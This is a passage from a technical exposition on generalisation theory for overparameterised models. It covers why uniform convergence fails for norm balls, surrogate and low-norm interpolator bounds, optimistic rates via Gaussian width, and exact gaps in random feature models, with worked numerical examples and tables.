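A more careful calculation can't rescue the norm ball. Zhou and colleagues prove that the largest gap between risk and training error within it grows at least in proportion to σ²·√(n/λ), which is 10σ² in the example. We can construct a predictor with a gap of about this size:

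1. Start from the true weights β, which have a squared norm of 5 and a risk of 1.
2. Add an error of 7 to the signal weights, in a direction at right angles to β. This adds 49 to the squared norm and 49 to the risk.
3. Choose junk weights that cancel a tenth of the resulting error on every training example. The changes in the predictions have a squared length of 0.49 · 10,000, so these weights add 49 to the squared norm.

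The total squared norm is 103, so the predictor lies inside the ball. Its risk is 50, because the junk weights have almost no effect on predictions for fresh inputs. On the training data, the error in the signal shrinks from 7 to 6.3, so the training error is about 1 + 6.3², or 41, and the gap between risk and training error is about 9.

No sensible training procedure would return this predictor, but a bound for the norm ball has to cover it. Excluding predictors with small norms would not help, since this predictor's norm is almost the same as the interpolator's.

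### Reversing the junk features

The tightest algorithm-dependent bound avoids that problem by covering only interpolators that the algorithm returns. Zhou and colleagues show that the bound still fails in the signal-plus-junk model, through the same kind of reversal as in the linear classifier.

Split the labels of a training sample into the part that the interpolator's signal weights predict and the part that its junk weights predict:

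y = X_S ŵ_S + X_J ŵ_J.

Now replace X_J with −X_J. The matrix XX′ stays the same, so the minimum-norm interpolator of the reversed sample has the same signal weights, and its junk weights are −ŵ_J. On the original sample, it predicts X_S ŵ_S − X_J ŵ_J, so its errors are

y − (X_S ŵ_S − X_J ŵ_J) = 2·X_J ŵ_J.

The junk weights fit what the signal weights leave over, which is almost exactly the label noise. The interpolator from the reversed sample subtracts this noise instead of adding it, so its error on each original example is about twice the noise, and its mean squared error is about 4σ². For example, suppose the true signal value is 2.2 and noise of 1 raises the label to 3.2. The original interpolator predicts about 2.2 + 1 = 3.2, and the one from the reversed sample predicts about 2.2 − 1 = 1.2, which misses the label by about 2.

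The interpolator from the reversed sample also has a risk close to σ². The two samples are equally probable, so for any δ below 1/2, T contains both samples of some pair. The bound must then be at least 4σ² − σ² = 3σ², but it would have to approach σ² to prove that the interpolator is consistent.

This result is less drastic than the one for classification, because a bound of 3σ² is not vacuous. Always predicting zero has a risk of 6 in the example, so a guarantee of 3 would still show that the interpolator had learned something. With unlimited junk features, the tightest bound is about 3σ². The junk weights learned from one typical sample can change the predictions on another by a vector of length at most about σ√n, which is also the length of the noise vector. The combined error vector therefore has length at most about 2σ√n, which makes the mean squared error at most about 4σ². Even the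 best possible two-sided bound thus leaves the interpolator's error uncertain by a factor of three.

Choosing another interpolator would not necessarily help. The theorem covers any consistent interpolator that minimises a convex function of the signal weights plus a convex function of the junk weights, provided the second function is unchanged when all junk weights flip sign together. The minimum-ℓ₁ interpolator and the interpolator closest to the true weights both have this form, although computing the latter requires knowing the true weights.

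Negrea and colleagues prove a related lemma by reversing the label noise instead of the junk features. The interpolator fitted to the reversed labels predicts the true signal minus the noise, so its error on the original labels is again 4σ². Their argument doesn't require dividing the features into signal and junk, and it covers Gaussian inputs with any benign spectrum, but it applies only to the minimum-norm interpolator. For sets of typical samples with probability above 2/3, they state that the expected largest gap cannot stay at or below 1.5σ² as n grows, and their proof gives the stronger value of 2σ².

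### Do one-sided bounds escape?

In all these examples, a good predictor has high error on a sample it was not trained on. This discrepancy is harmless because someone who relies on a model needs to know that its risk is not much higher than its training error, and here the risk is much lower than the error on the reversed sample. The reversal does not affect a one-sided bound.

Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody could prove a similar impossibility result for one-sided bounds over the algorithm's own outputs. If an algorithm is consistent, let T contain only the samples on which its output has a risk of at most σ² + ε, where ε tends to zero as n grows. The definition of consistency ensures that nearly all samples qualify for a suitable ε. Since no training error is negative, every predictor in H_T then satisfies

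risk − error on S ≤ σ² + ε

for every sample S. This is a valid one-sided uniform bound, and it tends to σ², exactly as required.

The bound also can't explain why the algorithm predicts well, because the choice of T assumes that it does. Zhou and colleagues see this largely as a question of viewpoint, since one can derive consistency from uniform convergence or the reverse. A one-sided bound would explain more if it covered a class that we could describe without knowing the risk of its members. The norm ball is such a class, but the predictor with a risk of 50 and a training error of 41 shows that one-sided bounds fail there too. Zhou and colleagues expected this, although their theorem covers only the absolute difference.

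Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof does not apply to one-sided bounds, but they argue that existing techniques control the absolute difference even when theorists state the result in one direction. That is clear for bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity, but PAC-Bayes bounds need a separate argument.

A PAC-Bayes bound concerns the average error of predictors drawn at random from a distribution Q, usually centred on the trained weights. It compares Q with a distribution P that someone fixed before seeing the data:

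kl(average training error ‖ average risk) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2n/δ) ) / (n − 1).

KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P, and kl measures the difference between two error rates in a similar way. The left-hand side is zero only if the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart, whichever is larger, so the inequality is itself two-sided.

Theorists can extend the bound to the trained network itself by adding the amounts by which the random perturbations change its risk and training error. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the extended bound is at least e^(−3/2), or about 0.22, times the tightest algorithm-dependent bound, minus a term that is small when the training error and generalisation gap are small. In the linear example, every such bound is therefore at least about 22%, although the risk can be as low as 0.004%.

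Nagarajan and Kolter call these guarantees nearly vacuous, a stronger claim than this calculation supports, since an error rate of 22% would be much better than guessing. Their lower limit is close to 1 for another common method, which uses the margin to absorb the effect of the perturbations. They suspect that no technique can turn a PAC-Bayes bound into a strictly one-sided bound on the trained network, but they do not prove it.

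Nagarajan and Kolter's examples don't contradict the known result that uniform convergence is necessary for learning in binary classification. In that result, a class of predictors is learnable if some algorithm approaches the best predictor in the class whatever the data distribution is. This is possible exactly when the class has finite VC dimension, which is also when uniform convergence holds for every distribution. The examples concern one algorithm on one distribution, where good prediction is possible even if the class isn't learnable in this sense.

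### How much damage does the result do?

Some commentators think the result seriously undermines the attempt to explain deep learning with generalisation bounds, especially together with the MNIST bounds that grew with more data. Their argument is strong for two-sided bounds on networks trained without regularisation, because Nagarajan and Kolter still got nearly vacuous bounds after restricting the class to what training actually finds.

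It is less clear how far the result extends to networks trained on real data. The proofs use the symmetry of Gaussian noise or of a sphere to turn a training sample into an equally probable one that the predictor gets wrong. Photographs have no obvious equivalent of this symmetry, and the experiment with wider spheres shows that a network can predict well without this weakness. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. In the later thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan limits the claim to "some example overparameterized settings" and suggests modifying uniform convergence as well as looking for new tools.

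If we set the linear classifier's junk weights to zero, the remaining classifier has only a few weights, predicts well and has a small uniform bound. By the theorem, no two-sided uniform bound can extend that guarantee to the original classifier. Negrea and colleagues instead apply uniform convergence only to a simpler substitute of this kind, and use other methods to bound the difference between its risk and that of the trained predictor.

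## Which weaker forms of uniform convergence give tight bounds?

Negrea and colleagues call the simpler substitute a *surrogate*. It appears only in the proof, so it can depend on things that nobody observes, such as the noise in each label. For an interpolator ŵ and a surrogate s, the generalisation gap of ŵ is the sum of three differences:

The risk of ŵ minus the training error of ŵ equals (risk of ŵ − risk of s) + (risk of s − training error of s) + (training error of s − training error of ŵ).

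Uniform convergence has to control only the surrogate's own gap, in the middle.

In linear regression, the surrogate is the minimum-norm interpolator for the same inputs with noise-free labels Xβ. In the signal-plus-junk model with 10,000 examples, ten signal features, a total junk variance of 100, |β|² = 5 and σ² = 1, the surrogate's risk is 1.0005. This is 0.0005 above the noise variance because the surrogate shrinks the signal slightly. Its training error on the actual labels is about 1 because it fits none of their noise. The interpolator's risk is 0.0010 higher than the surrogate's because it does fit the noise. The three differences are 0.0010, 0.0005 and 1, which add up to the interpolator's risk of 1.0015.

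The surrogate uses the junk features only to make up for the 1% shrinkage of the signal, so reversing them has little effect. The surrogate from the reversed sample has an error on the original sample only about 0.002 higher, whereas the same reversal raised the interpolator's error from 0 to 4. Negrea and colleagues prove, for Gaussian inputs, that the largest gap among all possible surrogates tends to zero under the effective-rank conditions for benign overfitting.

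A surrogate can also help when the labels have no noise. In the example with 41-bit strings, the learning rule mislabels the complement of each training string. Negrea and colleagues average the rule over fresh random values for the first k bits of every training string. This leaves the expected risk unchanged but lowers the error on the complements from 1 to about 2^−k. With k = 24 and 10,000 training strings, their bound on the generalisation gap is about 0.4%.

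In the regression example, however, uniform convergence accounts for only 0.0005 of the 1.0015 gap. The direct calculation that was already available gives the error from fitting the noise. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) add in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* that this approach does not show why a low norm matters and gives no guarantee for other low-norm interpolators.

### Low norm and zero training error together

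Zhou and colleagues keep the interpolator and shrink the class instead. They look for the worst risk among predictors that have both a low norm and zero training error:

max of the risk of w, over all w with |w| ≤ B and Xw = y.

The class contains only the minimum-norm interpolator if B is the smallest norm that allows interpolation, and it contains other interpolators if B is larger. This form of uniform convergence is weaker because the class depends on the training data. Vapnik and Leslie Valiant both used it in the early 1980s to analyse learning from noise-free labels. The reversal argument does not apply to it, since the interpolator from a reversed sample does not fit the original labels and so is not in the class.

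Neither a small norm nor zero training error is enough alone to rule out predictors with high risk. The previous section's predictor with a risk of 50 had a squared norm just below the interpolator's 105, but its training error was 41. We can construct an equally bad interpolator by adding an error of 7 to the minimum-norm interpolator's signal weights and using the junk weights to cancel the effect on every training example. The result fits all the labels and has a risk of about 50. But cancelling the error takes a squared norm of 49 · 10,000/100 = 4,900, so this predictor is far outside the ball.

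A random interpolator is usually a poor choice in classification too. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (Chen and El Alaoui, 2026) studies linear classifiers that label every training example correctly, for Gaussian inputs and many more dimensions than examples. All but an exponentially small share of these classifiers have nearly the same error rate, and in a wide range of settings gradient descent finds one with a lower rate. An earlier analysis that concluded good interpolators are abundant implicitly required the distance between the two classes to grow with the dimension.

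In the regression example, raising an interpolator's risk by 1 costs about 101 units of squared norm: 1 for the error in the signal weights and 100 for the junk weights that hide it. An interpolator with α times the minimum norm has 105·(α² − 1) units to spend, so the worst risk is about

1 + 105·(α² − 1)/101.

This is 1.22 for α = 1.1 and 2.30 for α = 1.5. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with unlimited junk features, the limit is exactly α²σ² when the total junk variance grows more slowly than n. That gives 1.21σ² and 2.25σ² for these two values of α. The values in the example are slightly higher because the signal also contributes to the norm.

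My calculation would be circular as a proof that the minimum-norm interpolator predicts well, since it starts from that interpolator's known risk.

 

Zhou and colleagues avoid the circular argument by starting from the interpolator with the lowest risk. Its risk is close to σ² when there are enough features. In the example, its squared norm is only about 0.15 above the minimum. Every interpolator whose norm is no larger has a risk of at most about 1.006, so this bound also applies to the minimum-norm interpolator.

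An interpolator is also consistent if its norm exceeds the minimum by a fixed amount. For the same junk variance, an extra norm of 1 can raise the risk by 0.21 with 10,000 examples, but by only 0.02 with a million. This tolerance is useful because training rarely finds the exact minimum-norm solution outside linear regression.

### A bound with a leading constant of 1

The exact limit depends on a special model, but it suggested a general bound. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that, in a wide range of problems, every interpolator with norm at most B satisfies

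risk ≤ B²·E|x|²/n + a term that tends to zero.

The main term is the square of the norm ball's Rademacher complexity. In the example, the noise contributes 100σ² to the squared norm and the inputs have an average squared length of 110, so the bound is 100σ² · 110/10,000 = 1.1σ².

Bounds of this general form were already known as *optimistic rates*, because they become tighter as the training error falls. In 2010, Nathan Srebro and co-authors proved one for a broad class of losses and data distributions, but with a factor of 200,000·(ln n)³ in front, which is about 156 million for 10,000 examples. The squared complexity tends to σ² here, not to zero, so the bound cannot prove consistency if this factor is above 1.

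Koehler and colleagues proved the conjecture for Gaussian inputs, with a theorem that covers any bounded, closed set K of weight vectors. They measure the size of K by its *Gaussian width*. The Gaussian width of a set S is the average of the largest |s·H| over all s in S, where H is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. After rescaling to match the input distribution, the width of K is the average of the largest output |w·x| that any w in K gives on a random input x. For a norm ball of radius B, the w that gives the largest output points along x, so the width is B·E|x|.

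The theorem allows us to split off k directions, usually those with the highest variance. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolator in K then satisfies

risk ≤ (1 + η)/n · [ W + (ρ + b)·√(2·ln(32/δ)) ]².

Here W is the Gaussian width in the remaining directions, ρ is the largest standard deviation of w·x in those directions over all w in K, and b is the standard deviation of the true signal there. The correction η is C·(√(ln(1/δ)/n) + √(k/n)) for a constant C of at most 66, and the theorem requires η to be at most 1.

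Separating out the ten signal features lowers the average squared length from 110 to 100, so the leading term falls from 1.1σ² to σ². With the signal's share of the norm included, the leading term is 1.05. The terms ρ and b are negligible because each junk feature has a tiny variance and the label does not depend on any of them.

These are leading-order values, not guarantees for 10,000 examples. With C = 66 and δ = 0.05, η would be 3.2 at that sample size, so the theorem would not apply. Applying it would take about 104,000 examples, and bringing η down to 0.1 would take 10 million.

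### Where the constant comes from

The proof rests on a comparison theorem that Yehoram Gordon published in 1985, now known as the Gaussian minimax theorem. Without splitting off any directions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let u be the error w − β, rescaled so that every direction of the inputs has variance 1. The risk is σ² + |u|². Interpolation means that Zu = ε, where Z is a matrix of independent standard normal numbers and ε is the label noise.
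2. Gordon's theorem lets us replace the matrix Z with two random vectors, G with n entries and H with one entry per feature. The interpolation condition becomes | |u|·G − ε | ≤ H·u. An upper bound on the worst risk in this simpler problem also holds for the original one, with high probability.
3. G and ε are almost at right angles, with squared lengths of about n and σ²n. The squared length of |u|·G − ε is therefore about n·(|u|² + σ²), which is n times the risk.
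4. The risk is thus at most about (H·u)²/n, and H·u is at most the Gaussian width plus a small term from β.

The third step is almost an equality, which is why no extra factor appears.

To prove that overfitting is benign, we also need to know how small the interpolator's norm is. Let T be the total variance in the directions that remain after the split. Koehler and colleagues show that the minimum norm is at most about |β| + σ·√(n/T) when the effective ranks of those directions are large. Multiplying its square by T/n gives

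risk ≤ about (σ + |β|·√(T/n))².

This tends to σ² if T grows more slowly than n, so uniform convergence over low-norm interpolators recovers the known conditions for benign overfitting. In the example, the formula gives 1.50, whereas using the actual norm gives 1.05. The formula gives a larger value because the norm bound adds the lengths of the signal weights and junk weights, even though they are at right angles. The correction also shrinks more slowly than in the direct analysis, because it contains √(k/n) instead of k/n.

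### Predictors that fit only part of the noise

Most training runs stop before the training error reaches exactly zero. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Rates*, extend the theorem to predictors with any training error. Apart from smaller terms, every predictor in a class with Rademacher complexity R satisfies

risk ≤ (√(training error) + R)².

The guarantee holds for all norms at once, so R can be based on each predictor's own norm. We can see how the guarantee behaves in the running example by adding an explicit ridge penalty, which makes the model fit less of the noise. The bounds below are leading-order values after splitting off the signal features.

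| Ridge penalty | Training error | Squared norm | Bound | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 105 | 1.05 | 1.002 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 87 | 1.05 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 30 | 1.10 | 1.003 |
| 900 | 0.84 | 5 | 1.31 | 1.042 |

With a penalty of 100, the junk weights fit half of each label's noise. The other half gives a training error of 0.25, whose square root is 0.5. The square-root term for the complexity of the junk weights is also about 0.5, so the two add up to about 1. Fitting more of the noise lowers the first term, raises the second by about the same amount, and barely changes the risk. *Optimistic Rates* proves that when the benign overfitting conditions hold, the risk stays close to σ² from the point where the norm is large enough to fit the signal all the way to interpolation.

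The simple bound is looser when overfitting is harmful. For isotropic features with the same signal and noise, the bound's leading term at p/n = 1.1 is 16, compared with a risk of 11.5. At p/n = 10 it is 6.1, compared with a risk of 5.6, and always predicting zero has a risk of 6. A refined version recovers the exact risk on both sides of the double descent peak. It measures the width only among predictors at a given distance from the true weights, so its formula contains |β|² and σ², which are unknown in practice.

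### Other losses

The same technique works for other losses if we first smooth them. The *Moreau envelope* of a loss f with parameter m is

f_m(ŷ, y) = min over u of [ f(u, y) + m·(u − ŷ)² ].

The Moreau envelope of a loss at a prediction ŷ is the smallest value, over all u, of the loss at u plus a penalty with weight m for the distance between u and ŷ. *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2022) proves that, apart from smaller terms, the expected envelope on new data is at most the training loss plus m·R², where R is the Rademacher complexity of the class of predictors.

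For squared loss, the envelope is m/(1 + m) times the loss itself. The theorem therefore gives

risk ≤ (1 + 1/m)·(training error) + (1 + m)·R².

The best choice, m = √(training error)/R, turns the right-hand side into (√(training error) + R)², the optimistic rate. The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŷ)² for labels of ±1, has the same property, so the bound also applies to max-margin classifiers. For losses that change at most M times as fast as the prediction, the best m bounds the gap by M·R, half what the standard argument gives.

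Computing an envelope can be difficult. In *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues replace it with the simpler condition that the square root of the loss changes by at most a constant times the change in the prediction. The square root of squared loss is |ŷ − y|, which meets this condition with a constant of 1. The difference between the square roots of the risk and the training error is then at most the constant times R, apart from smaller terms.

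This covers *phase retrieval*, for example, where the labels record the size of a linear function but not its sign. It also covers two-layer networks in which all hidden units share one weight vector. The bound holds even if training adjusts both layers.

For some of these models, it matters which loss we use to judge the interpolator. A single ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its linear part is zero or negative, so any such value fits a label of zero. As a result, on new data, the linear part of the minimum-norm interpolator approaches the minimum of a loss that ignores negative values when the label is zero but penalises them in full when the label is positive. The predictor that minimises this loss can differ from the best ReLU predictor under ordinary squared loss.

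### Inputs that are not Gaussian

All these theorems require exactly Gaussian inputs, or inputs that become Gaussian once a few features are fixed, because the proofs use Gordon's theorem. The 2022 work on Moreau envelopes includes simulations with eight input distributions, from two-valued to log-normal. In ridge regression with junk features, the bound stayed close to the risk for all eight.

But the bound can fail if the signal affects the scale of the junk features. Zhou, Dai and colleagues give an example with one standard normal signal feature x₁, label (1 + |x₁|)², and junk features that are each Gaussian noise multiplied by 1 + |x₁|. The junk features are uncorrelated with x₁, but they tend to be larger in magnitude when |x₁| is large. The Gaussian bound would limit the interpolator's risk to about 12.9 in this model, yet no linear predictor without an intercept has a risk below 19.6.

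The bound is too low because the largest labels occur on the inputs with the longest junk parts, where fitting them takes the least norm. Dividing each squared error by (1 + |x₁|)² gives a valid bound, but choosing these weights requires knowing how the signal affects the junk features.

### The cost of a larger norm or an unknown covariance

Even with Gaussian inputs, a tight bound can require detailed knowledge of their covariance. We can estimate E|x|² by averaging the squared lengths of the training inputs, but this average may be much too large to give a tight bound. If the ten signal features had a variance of 1,000 each, the average would be about 10,100, and the bound without a split would be 101σ². Splitting off those ten directions would bring the leading term back to σ². If the variances decrease gradually across directions, a good split depends on their values, which may be hard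 to estimate from fewer examples than dimensions.

The norm must also be close to the minimum, and whether it is depends on how training starts. Suppose there are 100 million junk features and gradient descent starts from random weights with a typical size of 0.001. The starting weights have a squared length of about 100, and nearly all of it lies in directions that training never changes. The final squared norm is then about 205 instead of 105, which raises the bound's leading term from 1.05 to 2.05. The actual risk rises by only about 0.0001, because the unchanged part of the starting weights is spread over features with tiny variances. The bound rises more because it also covers interpolators with the same extra norm in the form of errors in the signal weights.

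It is unclear which norm to use for deep networks. *Optimistic Rates* describes the search for the right complexity measure as an open question, and Koehler and colleagues leave it as a challenge to extend their theorem to these networks.

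## How large is the gap exactly in random feature models?

An upper bound on the risk can be loose because of its proof or because of the class of predictors it has to cover. *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (Yang, Bai and Mei, 2021) separates these two causes for a simple kind of neural network. It calculates the exact value of the largest gap between risk and training error in a norm ball, then compares that value with the risk of the minimum-norm interpolator. Because the value is exact, a better proof could not remove any difference between the two.

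### A two-layer network with a random first layer

In a random feature model, training changes only the output weights. The model has N hidden units, each with a random vector θ_j that stays fixed, and it predicts

f(x) = Σ a_j·φ(θ_j·x/√d),

where d is the number of measurements in the input x and φ is the activation function, such as ReLU. The inputs and the vectors θ_j all have length √d and point in random directions. The labels are β·x plus noise of variance σ².

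Since the hidden units never change, this is linear regression on N features, and the formula for the minimum-norm interpolator applies whenever N is larger than n. But the features are nonlinear functions of the input, and the number of parameters N no longer depends on the dimension d. In the theory, N, n and d grow together while N/d and n/d stay fixed. Below, ψ is n/d, and "very wide" means that N/d goes to infinity after this first limit is taken.

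### How the activation function acts as a ridge penalty

Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculate the risk of this model. Their result is easiest to understand by splitting the activation function into a straight part and a curved part. For ReLU and a standard normal input u,

max(0, u) = 0.40 + 0.5·u + remainder,

where the remainder has mean zero, variance 0.091 and no correlation with u. The straight part of each hidden unit is a linear measurement of x, which helps to predict the label. The remainders of two different units have a correlation of only about 1/d. Mei and Montanari prove that replacing all the remainders with independent Gaussian noise leaves the limiting test error unchanged.

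The remainders therefore have the same effect as the junk features in the signal-plus-junk model. In a very wide model, the interpolator predicts like ridge regression on the d original measurements with a penalty of κd, where κ is the variance of the remainder divided by the square of the slope. For ReLU, κ is 0.091/0.5², or 0.36. Mei and Montanari call this effect "self-induced regularization".

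Yang and colleagues object that the number and total variance of the junk features in linear regression are unnatural parameters with no clear counterpart in deep learning. In random feature models, both come from the activation function. A very wide ReLU model is equivalent to a signal-plus-junk model with d signal features of variance 1 and a total junk variance of 0.36d.

An explicit penalty helps only if the activation function imposes less than the best total penalty, which for d such signal features is d·σ²/|β|². With |β|² = 5 and σ² = 1, the best total is 0.2d. The activation function already imposes 0.36d, so any further penalty makes the predictions worse. Mei and Montanari prove that very wide models have a threshold in the ratio |β|²/σ², above which the best explicit penalty is zero and below which a positive one is better. Their formula gives a threshold of 2.75 for ReLU.

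For n/d = 3, with the same signal and noise, their formulas give the following values. The squared norm is scaled so that a linear function w·x has squared norm |w|².

| N/n | Bias | Variance | Excess risk | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 17.7 | 112 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.32 | 2.2 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 11.3 |
| Very wide | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 10.2 |

The risk has the double descent peak at N = n, but here the bias falls along with the variance. The signal lies in the same d directions however wide the network is, and each new hidden unit provides another measurement of them, whereas each extra feature in isotropic regression added a direction in which part of the signal could be lost. The widest models therefore perform best, and this result requires no assumption about missing features.

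In a very wide model, when ψ is large, the variance is approximately σ²/ψ and the bias is approximately κ²·|β|²/ψ². Both tend to zero as ψ grows, so overfitting is benign when there are many more examples than dimensions, but not when the ratio n/d stays fixed.

When N and n are proportional to d, random feature regression learns only the linear part of the target, and the rest acts like additional label noise. Mei and Montanari illustrate this with three targets: x₁ with noise of variance 0.5, x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 without noise, and x₁ + x₁x₂/√2 without noise. With 300 examples in 100 dimensions, the three test errors were almost the same. Learning quadratic functions takes closer to d² examples and hidden units. The formulas for large ψ therefore apply only while n is well below d², so ψ = 100 requires a dimension far above 100.

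### Three quantities to compare

Yang and colleagues take a norm ball whose squared radius is α times the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolator, with α slightly above 1. In most of their plots it is 1.5. They compare:

- U, the largest value of risk minus training error over all predictors in the ball.
- T, the highest risk of any interpolator in the ball, which is the quantity that Zhou and colleagues proposed for linear regression.
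- R, the risk of the minimum-norm interpolator itself.

An interpolator has zero training error, so the gap between its risk and its training error equals its risk. U and T are therefore maximums of the same gap, with T taken over fewer predictors, and R is the gap for one of those predictors, the trained model. So U ≥ T ≥ R, and both U and T are valid upper bounds on the trained model's risk.

This U is one-sided, whereas the proof that uniform convergence over the norm ball fails in the signal-plus-junk model covered only the absolute difference between risk and training error.

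### A hundred times more data

For very wide models, the three quantities change with ψ as follows. In the noisy case, the rates apply after subtracting σ².

| | With label noise | With 100 times more data | Without label noise | With 100 times more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | ψ^(1/2) | 10 times larger | ψ^(−1/2) | 10 times smaller |
| T | constant | unchanged | ψ^(−1) | 100 times smaller |
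| R | ψ^(−1) | 100 times smaller | ψ^(−2) | 10,000 times smaller |

With noisy labels, the classical bound grows as the model's test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter measured the same pattern on MNIST, but their bounds could have been growing because of slack in the proofs, which U does not have.

Without noise, all three quantities tend to zero, so uniform convergence explains why the interpolator predicts well. But it underestimates how fast the error falls with more data. Based on U, reducing the error tenfold would take a hundred times as many examples, when it takes about three times as many.

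The rates say nothing about absolute size. For a very wide ReLU model with |β|² = 5, σ² = 1 and α = 1.5, treating the remainders as independent noise gives these approximate values:

| | Noisy, ψ = 100 | Noisy, ψ = 10,000 | Noiseless, ψ = 100 | Noiseless, ψ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 86 | 890 | 2.3 | 0.24 |
| T | 1.70 | 1.52 | 0.012 | 0.00009 |
| R | 1.010 | 1.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.000000007 |

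A model that always predicts zero has a risk of 6 with noise and 5 without. With noise, therefore, U is vacuous and T is a useful guarantee at both sample sizes. Without noise, even U is low enough to show that the model has learned something.

### Where the growth comes from

The norm is the main cause of the gap. As in the signal-plus-junk model, fitting the noise takes a squared norm of about nσ² divided by the total junk variance. That variance is κd here, so the squared norm is about ψσ²/κ. For ReLU this is 2.75ψσ², or about 275 at ψ = 100 and σ² = 1, while the signal adds only about 5. Yang and colleagues find the same linear growth in their formulas, and a norm that levels off when the labels have no noise. In Belkin and colleagues' earlier theorem for kernel machines, the norm grows exponentially in n^(1/d), but the dimension is fixed.

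The worst predictors in the ball have most of this norm in wrong linear weights. In at least one direction of the d-dimensional input space, the training inputs vary less than fresh inputs. Random matrix theory gives the ratio of training variance to fresh variance in the least varied direction as (1 − 1/√ψ)², which is 0.81 for ψ = 100. An error of squared length B² in that direction adds B² to the risk but only 0.81·B² to the training error. The ball in the example has a squared radius of about 416, so this alone makes a gap of 79. Using some of the norm to lower the training error through the remainders raises the gap to 86.

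For large ψ, the shortfall in variance is about 2/√ψ, so U is roughly proportional to the squared norm divided by √ψ. The squared norm grows like ψ with noise and stays constant without it, so U grows like √ψ in the first case and shrinks like 1/√ψ in the second. Yang and colleagues checked this relation separately by letting the squared radius grow as ψ^p for five values of p between 0 and 1, and U changed as ψ^(p − 0.5) each time. They also note that a standard Rademacher complexity argument gives an upper bound with the same dependence on norm and sample size. The classical proof is therefore about as good as it can be for this class, apart from constants, and the guarantee is useless because of the class itself.

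T stays bounded because an interpolator must fit the training data exactly. If its linear weights are off by a vector v, canceling the resulting errors on the training data takes a squared norm of about |v|²·ψ/κ. With noisy labels, the ball leaves about (α − 1)·σ²·ψ/κ of squared norm for this. Both expressions grow in proportion to ψ, so the largest possible |v|² stays near (α − 1)·σ², which is 0.5 in the example and is the value that the excess of T approaches. Without noise, the available squared norm is fixed while the amount needed for a given v grows with ψ, so T falls as 1/ψ.

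### Wider networks

Uniform convergence captures the effect of width better. Yang and colleagues fix n/d at 1.5 and the noise variance at 0.1, and increase the number of hidden units, N. U, T, R and the minimum squared norm all fall towards their very wide limits, and the distance to the limit shrinks as 1/N. Both guarantees thus correctly predict that a wider model will have lower risk, whereas a bound based on parameter count would predict higher risk. However, the gap between each guarantee and R never falls below the gap between their very wide limits, which is not zero.

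The norm also explains this success. In Mei and Montanari's formulas, the excess risk and the squared norm are each a constant plus a multiple of n/(N − n). So for a fixed training set size, the risk is linear in the squared norm as the width varies. In the ReLU example above, the risk falls by about 0.17 each time the squared norm falls by 1.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, study this relation for more general random features. They find that above the interpolation threshold, the risk rises almost linearly with the norm if the ridge penalty is small, so the second descent disappears when they plot the risk against the norm instead of N. But the norm does not determine the risk, because the same norm can occur both below and above the threshold, and the model above it has the lower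 risk.

### How the formulas come about

U is the maximum of a quadratic function of N weights inside a ball, and no explicit solution exists for a particular dataset. Yang and colleagues reach the limit in three steps.

1. They replace the ball with a penalty. For each λ, they maximise risk − training error − λ·(squared norm) over all weights, add λ times the squared radius, and then choose the λ that gives the smallest total. Normally this trick requires a convex problem. Quadratic problems with a single quadratic constraint are a known exception, so the smallest total equals U exactly. For T, they add one multiplier for each training example to enforce interpolation.
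2. The penalised problem has an explicit solution that involves the inverse of a large random matrix. After averaging over the noise and the direction of β, what remains is a handful of traces, which are sums of diagonal entries, of products containing that inverse.
3. They obtain all the traces from one function. They build a matrix with N + n rows, with one block for the hidden units, one for the training examples, and the feature matrix linking them, and attach five adjustable parameters to its parts. Changing a parameter changes the logarithm of the determinant at a rate equal to one of the traces. Mei and Montanari had already found the limit of this log-determinant for their own calculation of the test error, so its derivatives give U and T.

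The limit depends on two unknown numbers that solve a pair of equations, and the final expressions have dozens of terms. To check them, Yang and colleagues maximised both quantities directly on simulated data with 500 hidden units, 300 examples and 200 dimensions, averaging 20 runs for each point. The check covers balls of different sizes at n/d = 1.5, with noise-free labels, so it does not test their most important finding, the growth of U with noisy data.

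### How much of this is proved?

Yang and colleagues obtained the exponents in the table by evaluating the formulas numerically and fitting straight lines to the results on logarithmic scales. They argue that the fits are reliable because the curves contain no randomness. This is reasonable, though a fit over a finite range can't rule out a slow drift in the slope. For R, the exponents follow directly from Mei and Montanari's result for very wide models. For U and T, the informal argument about what it takes to hide errors gives the same exponents as the fits, so they are unlikely to be an artifact of the plotting range.

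The formulas for the "exact gap" of the title depend on two assumptions about random matrices, which Yang and colleagues state but do not prove. The first is that the penalised problems have finite solutions once λ is above some threshold, and that the feature matrix stays well away from losing rank, so that interpolation never requires an enormous norm. The second is that taking the derivatives of the log-determinant before or after letting d go to infinity gives the same result. Both are plausible, and heuristic papers in this area often use them without comment.

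A smaller issue is that R relies on an unproven exchange of limits. Mei and Montanari prove their formula for a fixed positive ridge penalty and then let the penalty go to zero. They conjecture that this gives the risk of the minimum-norm interpolator.

Koehler and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that the excess of T stays constant because Yang and colleagues hold α fixed. The constant excess is therefore weak evidence about uniform convergence over interpolators as a method. A ball with any fixed amount of slack includes inconsistent interpolators, as the limit of α²σ² in linear regression showed. Yang and colleagues' α multiplies the squared norm, so the corresponding value is ασ², which matches the 1.52 in the example. Koehler and colleagues leave open whether T would approach σ² in this model if α approached 1.

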